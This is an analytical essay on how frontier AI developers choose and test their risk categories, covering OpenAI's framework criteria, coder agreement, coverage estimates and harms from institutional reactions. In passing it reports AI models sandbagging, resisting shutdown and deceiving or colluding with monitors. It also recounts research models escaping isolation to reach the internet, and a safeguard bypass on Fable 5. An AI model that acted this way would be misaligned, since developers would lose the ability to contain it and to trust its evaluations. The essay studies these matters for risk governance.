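- **Plausible.** The first part of the pathway is easy to describe. Someone uses a model to hold millions of personal conversations and changes how people vote. The link from a changed vote to mass death or economic collapse is longer and less certain. A pathway through a few powerful people is shorter, for example if a model persuades an official to start a conflict or a laboratory worker to release a pathogen.
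- **Measurable.** Researchers can measure changes of opinion in controlled experiments, and OpenAI had already rated its own models. What they cannot easily measure is how closely a change of opinion tracks the potential for severe harm, which is what the criterion requires.
- **Severe.** A lost election does not by itself kill thousands of people, and OpenAI's definition has no unit for damage to democracy. But one plausible catastrophic scenario is enough to meet the criterion, and the old critical threshold supplies several.
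- **Net new.** Political propaganda is old. The criterion also counts cost and scale, however, and in 2021 nobody could cheaply hold a separate, well-informed conversation with every voter in a country.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Opinions usually change slowly, and people can change them back. Political persuasion fits this criterion worst, although a country cannot always repeat an election or undo what the winner did.

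By this reading, ordinary political persuasion fails at least one criterion and perhaps three, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing it. Extreme persuasion, of the kind that OpenAI's critical level described, is harder to exclude, so the result depends on how broadly a developer defines the category. In the same revision, OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement separately because faster research could bring new dangers before anyone could control them, even though self-improvement, like persuasion, doesn't kill anyone directly.

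OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the compliance document. It defines this as risks from the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. California's definition has no such category, so OpenAI probably brought it back because of the EU's Code.

Harmful manipulation has only a heading and a short explanation, while the other three risks in the document each have three tiers, with a description and examples. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the area is new, and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. This is a little odd, since its 2023 framework defined four levels for persuasion. The document also includes tiers for loss of control, even though most of them are exploratory too.

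OpenAI's main argument is that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This is partly right, because a persuasive paragraph may be homework for one user and part of a network of fake accounts for another, and a test of the model alone can't tell them apart. But monitoring can't delay a release, because it begins afterwards. It also depends on what the monitors look for. In November 2026 OpenAI described its investigations of released models. They cover four things: cyberattacks, biological misuse, illicit copying of a model through its outputs, and misbehaviour by the model itself, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Influence operations are not on that list, though OpenAI may investigate them separately, as it said it would in 2025.

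### How a developer could test persuasion

To set tiers for persuasion, a developer would need a test and a level of performance that marks each tier. For example, it could arrange for a new model and a group of professional fundraisers to hold similar conversations with members of the public, then compare how much money people gave. Real donations would be better evidence than questionnaire answers, because people can say they have changed their minds without acting differently. The developer could set a tier at the point where the model raised more than the professionals.

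A model that passed this point would strengthen the case that the risk is net new, since a campaign has to pay each fundraiser but can run a model in thousands of conversations at once. The result would be weaker evidence that the risk is severe, because giving to a charity at the end of a conversation is very different from acting against one's own interest.

The developer would also have to decide whether to test hidden influence. A test could compare two groups: one uses a chatbot that helps with everyday tasks and quietly favours one side whenever a certain political question comes up, while the other has a single conversation in which the chatbot argues its case openly. A model might be much more persuasive in one setting than the other, so a developer that tested only one could wrongly conclude that its model was fairly harmless.

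Neither test would show how manipulation could lead to thousands of deaths, so even finding that a model is very persuasive would not prove that OpenAI had misapplied its severity criterion. But the company could base tiers for harmful manipulation on the results.

### Research categories

OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. Staff develop threat models and tests for them, share summaries of their findings where feasible, and periodically review whether the evidence justifies a change. The 2025 framework lists five:

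| Research Category | The capability | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also at High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests from how it performs in real conditions | Use better tests or assume a cautious upper limit |
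| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving people, colluding with monitors or sabotaging protections | Require safeguards that still work against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone make a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

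Some abilities are dangerous mainly because they weaken protection against other risks. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a biology test could make a High capability look harmless. It makes sense to group these abilities separately because they affect every category.

Nuclear weapons are there for a different reason. OpenAI had tracked them in 2023, and they can clearly cause severe and irreversible harm. The company moved them because important information about building a working weapon is secret, so it cannot study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These barriers are a good reason to think the risk from a chatbot is low, but the secrecy only makes that risk harder for OpenAI to measure.

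The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Domino and Weedon discuss, tested whether the line between risks to track and risks to research was in the right place. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's models used an internal software package service to reach the internet and to post messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

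Evading isolation and acting for a long time without direction are closest to two of OpenAI's Research Categories, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy. In its 2025 description of the tracked cyberattack category, OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass sandboxing or monitoring could weaken the company's control of every other risk. But neither Research Category had a capability threshold that would by itself have required stronger isolation.

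After the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. It is mostly about how OpenAI contains and monitors its models at each stage, and less about how the company decides which risks deserve a threshold.

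### Four developers' lists

OpenAI was still using its 2025 categories in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic has changed its framework more often. It introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the policy reached version 3.4 in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The entries below for Google and Meta come from 2025 versions of their frameworks, and either company may have changed its list since.

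| Risk | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) | Google (version 3, September 2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No separate threshold | Tracked | Not tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
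| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Not tracked |
| A model that acts against its developer's wishes | Research only | Tracked, as sabotage | Early approach | Not tracked |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Not tracked | Tracked | Not tracked |

All four agree completely only on chemical and biological weapons. The differences elsewhere show that the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. For example, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation only five months after OpenAI had concluded that persuasion didn't belong in its framework. The differences don't necessarily reflect how much a company worries about a risk, because a developer can build strong safeguards against a risk without giving it a threshold.

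Tracking a risk also has different consequences at different companies. GovAI explains that Anthropic's first policy set capability levels and the protections required at each, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3 centres on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own in every such case, so listing a risk now leads more reliably to a published argument about safety than to a pause.

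### Should a risk have to be measurable?

The best argument for a short list is that a developer should act on every risk it lists. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. No company could take such measures for all 1,700 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

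Testable entries are also easier to enforce. If a company commits to act when a model can automate attacks on well-defended computer systems, employees and outside evaluators can argue about whether the model can do so. A commitment only to watch for harm to democracy is compatible with almost any decision. Adding many vague entries could make a framework look more responsible while committing the company to very little.

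Even a precise threshold leaves some discretion. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some work on its most capable models but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on when the company considered its safeguards adequate and whether a model that "may have reached" the Critical level counts as having reached it.

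The case against the measurability criterion starts with OpenAI's requirement that a risk meet all five of its criteria. A mistake on any one of them is enough to keep a serious risk off the list. If a serious risk had an 80% chance of passing each criterion, and the chances were independent, it would pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would differ. A mistake on any of the other four criteria would at least be about the risk itself, but a risk can fail the measurability criterion just because nobody has done the research.

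The choice of which risks to track can also become circular. Developers put most of their testing effort into tracked risks, so tests for those risks improve. Untracked risks get less attention and remain hard to measure, which becomes the reason for not tracking them. OpenAI's Research Categories are a sensible response because they commit the company to developing tests. But persuasion did not become a Research Category in 2025, although more tests existed for it than for some of the capabilities that did. The framework also sets no deadline for making a Research Category a Tracked Category or removing it from the list.

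The criteria also favour harms that are sudden and easy to attribute to a model. An institutional reaction, such as a school punishing pupils because of a faulty detector, is usually too small, too slow and too easy to reverse to qualify. This is true even when many institutions react in the same way, and better tests wouldn't change it.

A developer could keep its list of tracked risks short without requiring every risk on it to be measurable. It could first decide which risks are severe and plausible enough to deserve a commitment, then base the kind of commitment on how good the tests are. Cyberattacks would have thresholds that can stop a release. Manipulation might have provisional tiers, as loss of control already does in OpenAI's compliance document, with a deadline for replacing them and a cautious rule for releases in the meantime. This would take more work than leaving the risk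 out, and some provisional tiers would turn out to be wrong. But outsiders could see that the developer considered the risk serious and did not yet know how to test for it. Under OpenAI's current criteria, a risk can be missing from the list either because OpenAI cannot measure it or because OpenAI considers it minor.

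## Checking a taxonomy's coverage and reliability

A developer can test even carefully chosen categories by checking whether the definitions are clear, whether different people put the same case in the same category, whether the list covers harms that have already happened, and whether an earlier version anticipated harms that happened later. Reliability is the agreement between people who use the list, and coverage is the share of harms for which the list has a category.

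A clear definition settles how to classify an awkward case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one of them, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers classified the harm as loss of rights and freedoms rather than physical harm because nobody was injured. They also had to name one main failure, and chose the detector's unreliability. They noted that nobody at the school had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Allowing only one cause per incident makes results easy to count, but here the counts omit the school procedure that turned an ordinary error into a dangerous one.

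Frontier developers publish definitions for at least the risks they track, but they publish much less about the other three checks. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming paper and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) both report agreement between raters, but Anthropic's raters judged whether attacks had succeeded, and OpenAI's clinicians judged whether answers were acceptable. Neither figure shows whether two people would choose the same risk category. Microsoft came closest to checking anticipation when it reported that a year of red-teaming had confirmed some predictions in its taxonomy of agent failures and disproved others. No frontier developer appears to have published a coverage rate for its own list.

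### Agreement between coders

A simple percentage makes coders look better than they are, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and, like the Fleiss's kappa in Anthropic's red-teaming study, is 1 when agreement is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 cases into four categories and agree on 84 of them. Each coder puts 40% of the cases in the first category, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both have picked the first category 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), the second 9%, the third 4% and the fourth 1%. They would therefore have agreed 30% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.77.

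The same 84% agreement would mean much less if there were only two categories and both coders put 90% of cases in one of them. The coders would then agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.11. Safety teams often face this situation, because most conversations with a chatbot are harmless.

OpenAI reports simple percentages, which, unlike kappa, don't correct for chance agreement. Its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance was desirable. If each clinician had called half of the responses undesirable, chance agreement would have been 50%, and kappa would have been between 0.42 and 0.54. OpenAI described the reliability as fair. It uses the disagreements to see where professional opinions differ, which is sensible, since good psychiatrists may disagree about how to answer someone in distress.

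Jiao and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. On a random sample of 150 incidents, two coders reached 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. They found it especially hard to separate improper use from malicious use. Jiao and colleagues therefore treated all their findings about failures as provisional.

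*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Its coders agreed less about what happened in an incident than about why. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Agreement depends on the coders and their instructions as well as on the categories, so a developer would have to test its taxonomy with the people who will use it.

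Rare categories are a particular problem for automated coders. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to sort passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from British companies. They checked 474 passages by hand. The model had labelled 40 of these as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong. When they manually reviewed every such label across all the reports, they found real disclosures of harm in only seven reports. A developer that used a model to count rare harms in its chat logs could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

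### Estimating how many risks are missing

High reliability does not show that a list is complete, because coders can agree perfectly that a case belongs under "Other". One way to estimate what is missing is capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method also works with lists.

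As an illustration, imagine that two teams search separately for risks. Team A finds 40 and Team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team B found half of Team A's risks. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 risks are half of the total:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different risks (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain.

The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Suppose they have the same training and have read the same papers, so they share 28 risks instead of 20. The formula now gives a total of about 43, of which they have found 42. The developer would conclude that it had missed one risk, when the overlap was large because of the teams' shared background. If the teams look in very different places, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

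The formula also covers only risks that each team had some chance of finding. If both teams consist of engineers who never consider what schools do, neither can identify the risk that a faulty detector accuses an honest pupil of cheating. The formula's estimate of 10 missing risks does not include this one, and adding more teams of such engineers would not uncover it.

In 2009, for example, two hospital teams in England each used failure mode and effects analysis to list what could go wrong when staff gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 147, of which the two teams together had found 83.

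*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the teams' lists with incidents that hospital staff had reported over the previous three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, which neither team had listed although staff reported them more often than any other failure. The teams could have used capture-recapture to estimate that they had missed about 64 failures, but the estimate would not have shown that the most common failure was among them.

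Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 staff who had not taken part and asked what was missing. Three replied, all senior doctors, and one immediately noticed several gaps, including the failure to check for allergies. Outsiders can therefore help find gaps if they have a reason to answer.

The 59% is uncertain, because staff report only some incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so AI developers may not have even one good list to compare with another.

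### Comparing model cards, research and incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers describe with those that researchers describe and with harms in the news. They downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections contained nothing substantive about risk, usually because the developer had left the standard template blank. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. After removing duplicates and merging similar entries, the researchers had a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

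For the views of researchers they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then contained 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For actual harms they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, to which people submit reports, mostly from the news, and whose volunteer editors group reports about the same event. The researchers then compared how each source was divided among the Repository's seven domains. Five of the domains came out as follows:

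| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' mentions fell into the other two domains: discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions and 27% of incidents) and system failures and limitations (37% and 24%). Developers can see these problems by testing a model, and they are also common in the news. Developers rarely mentioned fraud and targeted manipulation, which made up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

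Even when developers mentioned such a risk, they sometimes described it too vaguely for anyone to design a safeguard. The card for one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". This is a capability, and the description leaves out who might use it, for what or against whom.

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract and sort the risks. Its output matched that of human coders on 90% of 50 sampled cards for extraction and on 84% of 50 risks for sorting. On the Repository's entries, which people had sorted by hand, its domain matched theirs 83% of the time. If it used the seven domains in about the same proportions as the Repository does today, chance agreement would be about 17%, and kappa would be close to 0.8. Many of its errors were arguable. For example, it classified a risk about "a purpose unintended by its creators" as malicious use, while the Repository listed it under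 system failures.

Errors of this size cannot explain the gap between 4% and 22% for malicious use. The smaller gap between researchers and incidents is less certain, because people sorted the researchers' risks while GPT-4o sorted the incidents and tended to put too many under malicious use.

These shares reveal less about coverage than they seem to, because a list covers a harm if it has a suitable category, however few entries that category contains. The 4% shows that developers paid little attention to malicious use, but the category existed. GPT-4o also had to assign every case to one of the seven domains, with no "none of these" option, so the comparison could not reveal a missing domain.

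A second analysis shows how a forced choice can hide such a gap. Rao and colleagues sorted the same catalogue using DeepMind's six areas of risk, none of which covered system failures and limitations. GPT-4o put many of those risks under representation and toxicity, which grew to over 62% of the total. Because the missing category inflated this figure, it could mislead readers into thinking that developers were preoccupied with offensive and biased output.

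Jaworski and Sutton avoided this problem by letting a model invent its own labels for risks. They had developed ten categories for the AI risks that companies describe in annual reports, and wanted to check whether they had missed any. The model produced 107 labels for 96 passages. The researchers grouped the labels by hand into broad themes, all of which fit within the ten categories. A developer could easily repeat this test with red-teaming reports or user complaints.

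The same study also shows that a taxonomy can have good coverage but poor reliability. When the researchers compared which of the ten categories the model and a person chose, the average overlap was only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. They think this is partly because the model often added valid labels that the person had left out. Even so, broad categories tend to raise coverage and lower reliability, because almost any risk fits somewhere and many fit in several places.

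The *AI Model Risk Catalog* has other limits as evidence about frontier developers. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and most of the cards don't come from frontier developers. Many people also copy risk sections from one another, and the researchers kept duplicates when they calculated the shares, so a few popular texts count many times. The cards predate most of today's AI agents. The incidents come from the news, which seldom covers slow harms such as a gradual loss of skills. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' interest in social and economic harm as forward-looking, even though few such incidents are on record.

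### Incident databases as a test of coverage

A developer can check its taxonomy for gaps by sorting recorded incidents into its categories. If many do not fit, something is missing. This check cannot reveal gaps for kinds of harm that do not get recorded, so the taxonomy may be incomplete even if every incident fits.

Incident databases define "incident" differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions include potential harm while others exclude it. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), AIAAIC, one of the main repositories, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public. That definition would exclude gradual harms, such as pupils slowly ceasing to solve problems for themselves.

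The choice of source can also change which harms look common. In Rao and colleagues' analysis, almost all malicious-use incidents involved fraud or disinformation, and very few involved cyberattacks or weapons. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset drawn from news reports, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18% of all incidents. A developer with weak categories for cyberattacks would do well if it tested its taxonomy on the first set, but badly on the second.

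The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database from the original reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. The model classifies each one by its cause, by the Repository's domains and subdomains, and by its level of risk under the EU's AI Act. It also rates the severity of 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

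Ten of those 13 came from an earlier harm taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The additions suggest that the original ten did not cover all the incidents people were reporting.

The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page warns that the scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. If a newspaper wrote about a pupil whom a school had wrongly accused of using AI, the case could enter the database and be rated, but the scale could not rate the growing distrust between teachers and pupils across thousands of schools. The page also notes that reporting is voluntary, which biases the sample, and that some reports contain little detail.

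In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two reviewers was 0.56 on the level of risk under the AI Act and 0.31 on the severity of harm, even though they had the same instructions and reports. The sample is small, but the low agreement on severity matters because developers use severity to decide which risks to track.

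With the original instructions, four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act levels. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to study the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. For all five kinds of classification, Opus 4.6 with the new instructions agreed with the reviewers' final joint decisions at least as well as the two reviewers had originally agreed with each other.

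This is encouraging for anyone sorting thousands of reports, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to write them. It plans a larger study, with some incidents set aside for testing. The human standard for severity was also low, so a model can match it without being very reliable.

### Did earlier lists anticipate later harms?

To test whether a list of risks anticipated harms, researchers need to know when it was written and what happened afterwards. The hospital study cannot test this because the incidents happened before the teams drew up their lists. The closest test for AI uses financial filings, in which companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can face legal liability for misleading disclosures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these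 filings to check whether companies had named the relevant type of risk before each of 1,901 AI incidents.

The researchers used the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains to classify both the incidents and the passages about AI in companies' filings. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the coding. A smaller Claude model coded a sample of the incidents and agreed with Opus on risk types, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. A comparison with a human coder is better evidence, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. It gave a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels for 100 incidents.

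Companies had named the type of risk in advance for 45% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, they named it neither beforehand nor in their next filing. Companies had anticipated 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 1% of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for instance, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not name that type of risk in its filing before the incident or in the one after it.

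Some companies name many more types of risk than others, which could have produced this pattern by chance. To check, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. This gave 54% for system failures and 29% for the social harms, so chance does not explain why companies missed nearly all of the social harms. Researchers also neglect some of these harms. In *The AI risk repository*, damage to the information ecosystem accounts for 1% of the risks and appears in only 16% of the documents.

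When an incident involved a type of risk the company had not named beforehand, it named that risk in its next filing or reported the incident only 9% of the time.

Allmendinger and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on how broad the categories are. When they used the Repository's seven domains instead of its 24 subdomains, the share of incidents that companies never anticipated or acknowledged fell from 50% to 42%. If any mention of harm from AI had counted, the share would have fallen to 26%. A developer can therefore raise its measured coverage by merging categories, without learning anything new about the risks.

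However, filings are a poor substitute for safety taxonomies. Alphabet's DeepMind listed cheaper disinformation campaigns among its 21 risks in 2021, but in its filings Alphabet had not anticipated any of its incidents involving social harms, a group that includes disinformation. The company's researchers knew about the risk, but its lawyers may not have thought it would cost investors money. The study also left out companies that did not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

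Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a frontier developer's safety taxonomy covered later incidents. DeepMind's 2021 catalogue would be a good place to start, because Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as either observed or anticipated. Researchers could leave the list unchanged, collect incidents from 2022 onwards, and ask independent coders to assign each one to a heading or to "none". They could then report the share of incidents that fit a heading, the agreement between coders, and how many of the anticipated risks had since occurred.

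Anyone checking a taxonomy against past incidents would have to be careful about hindsight. The heading on material harm from misinformation fits the case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide, but it also fits many others. A tester would not have known from that heading to check whether a chatbot asks why someone wants to replace chloride. A stricter criterion is whether the entry was specific enough for someone to design a test that could have revealed the problem.

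A risk that never occurs is also hard to score. The developer may have been wrong to worry, or it may have prevented the harm because the risk was on its list. This is a particular problem for tracked lists, which cover catastrophes that developers hope will never happen. Near misses can provide some evidence. For example, the Hugging Face break-in would count as a success for OpenAI in a coverage test because two of its Research Categories already described that kind of behaviour, although naming it did not prevent the incident.

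## Tracing harm that comes through the reactions of institutions

Some harms are hard to place in any taxonomy because the people who caused them were responding to a model instead of using it. This happens on a small scale when a school punishes an honest pupil because a faulty detector flagged their work as AI-written. A government would cause greater harm by shutting down a useful model over a trivial flaw.

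### From a model to a bystander

The pathway has four steps:

1. A developer releases a model, or somebody announces what a model can do.
2. An institution forms a belief about it, for example that pupils are cheating or that attackers will soon have a new tool.
3. The institution changes its conduct. It might buy software, ban a product or close a website.
4. Other people bear the cost or gain the protection.

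The people at the fourth step may never have used the model. The institution may not have used it either, since a news report is enough to change what a head teacher believes.

An institutional reaction is not a harm in itself. It is protective if the belief behind it is roughly right and the response prevents more damage than it causes. It is mistaken if the belief is wrong, either about what models can do or about the particular case. It is disproportionate if the belief is right but the institution could have got much the same protection with a far less burdensome response.

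One decision can protect some people and wrong others, so an analyst has to consider each affected group separately. It is also fairer to judge institutions by what they could have known when they acted. For example, a hospital that evacuates after a bomb threat has not made a mistake just because there was no bomb.

### An illustration with 10,000 essays

Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by chatbots. Its detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the essays students wrote themselves. These figures are invented for illustration.

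| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 980 | 9,020 | 10,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only one honest essay in 50, but 18% of the essays it flags are honest (180 of 980). That share rises as cheating gets rarer. If chatbots had written only 100 of the essays, the detector would flag 80 of them and 198 honest ones, so 71% of the flags would be wrong. If a school buys a detector because of alarming stories from elsewhere, but few of its own pupils cheat, most of the pupils it accuses could be honest.

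No model output harmed the 180 pupils who were wrongly flagged. The school's check protects pupils who compete for grades with the 800 cheats, but it is mistaken about the 180. If the school expelled every cheat for a first offence, its reaction would also be disproportionate, even where the detector was right.

The harm depends on what the school does with a flag. If a teacher asks each pupil to explain their essay, the harm is mostly 180 awkward conversations, but if the school automatically fails every flagged essay, it punishes 180 pupils who did nothing wrong.

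### Evidence on false accusations

Real detectors have made much worse errors than this one, at least for some writers. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. They rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders.

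All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on only about three. A school that checks one detector's result with another therefore gets less protection than it might expect, because the same plain style of writing can trigger a false flag from both. The detectors date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

Some institutions have made accusations on even weaker grounds. Verma (2023) reported in The Washington Post's *A professor accused his class of using ChatGPT* that in May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' assignments. ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise its own writing, but the instructor withheld grades from students who were about to graduate. The university cleared several students and said nobody failed the class or missed graduation because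 of the incident.

That August, Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-checking software. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that the company's claimed 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags.

There is less evidence on how many false flags lead to punishment. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. Some students whose cases it dismissed may have cheated, and some whose cases it upheld may have been honest, so the figure is only a rough guide to the number of false accusations.

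### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

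The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

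If those tests are right, the government was correct that a bypass existed but overestimated what an attacker would gain from it. The order would then be mistaken or disproportionate. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publicly disclose a specific threat that outsiders could assess. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

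It is also unclear who decided that Americans should lose access. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, thinks the government wanted to block everyone and used export controls because they were the legal tool available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). If he is wrong, the wider shutdown was partly a side effect of Anthropic's inability to tell American users from others.

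The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers and Anthropic's foreign employees had lost access to the models. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that the order disarmed defenders. They had some grounds for concern, since Mozilla had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in Firefox.

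This shows what defenders stood to lose, which is weaker evidence than a record of what went wrong during those weeks. Nobody appears to have identified an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Fable 5, and defenders could still use Anthropic's other models.

The order may also have had some benefits. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also agreed to report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than before, so some of the harm to users continued after the models returned.

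### The PHP shutdowns of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a research team at Calif developed working attacks with some help from AI. PHP's maintainers warned users on 20 October and released fixes the next day.

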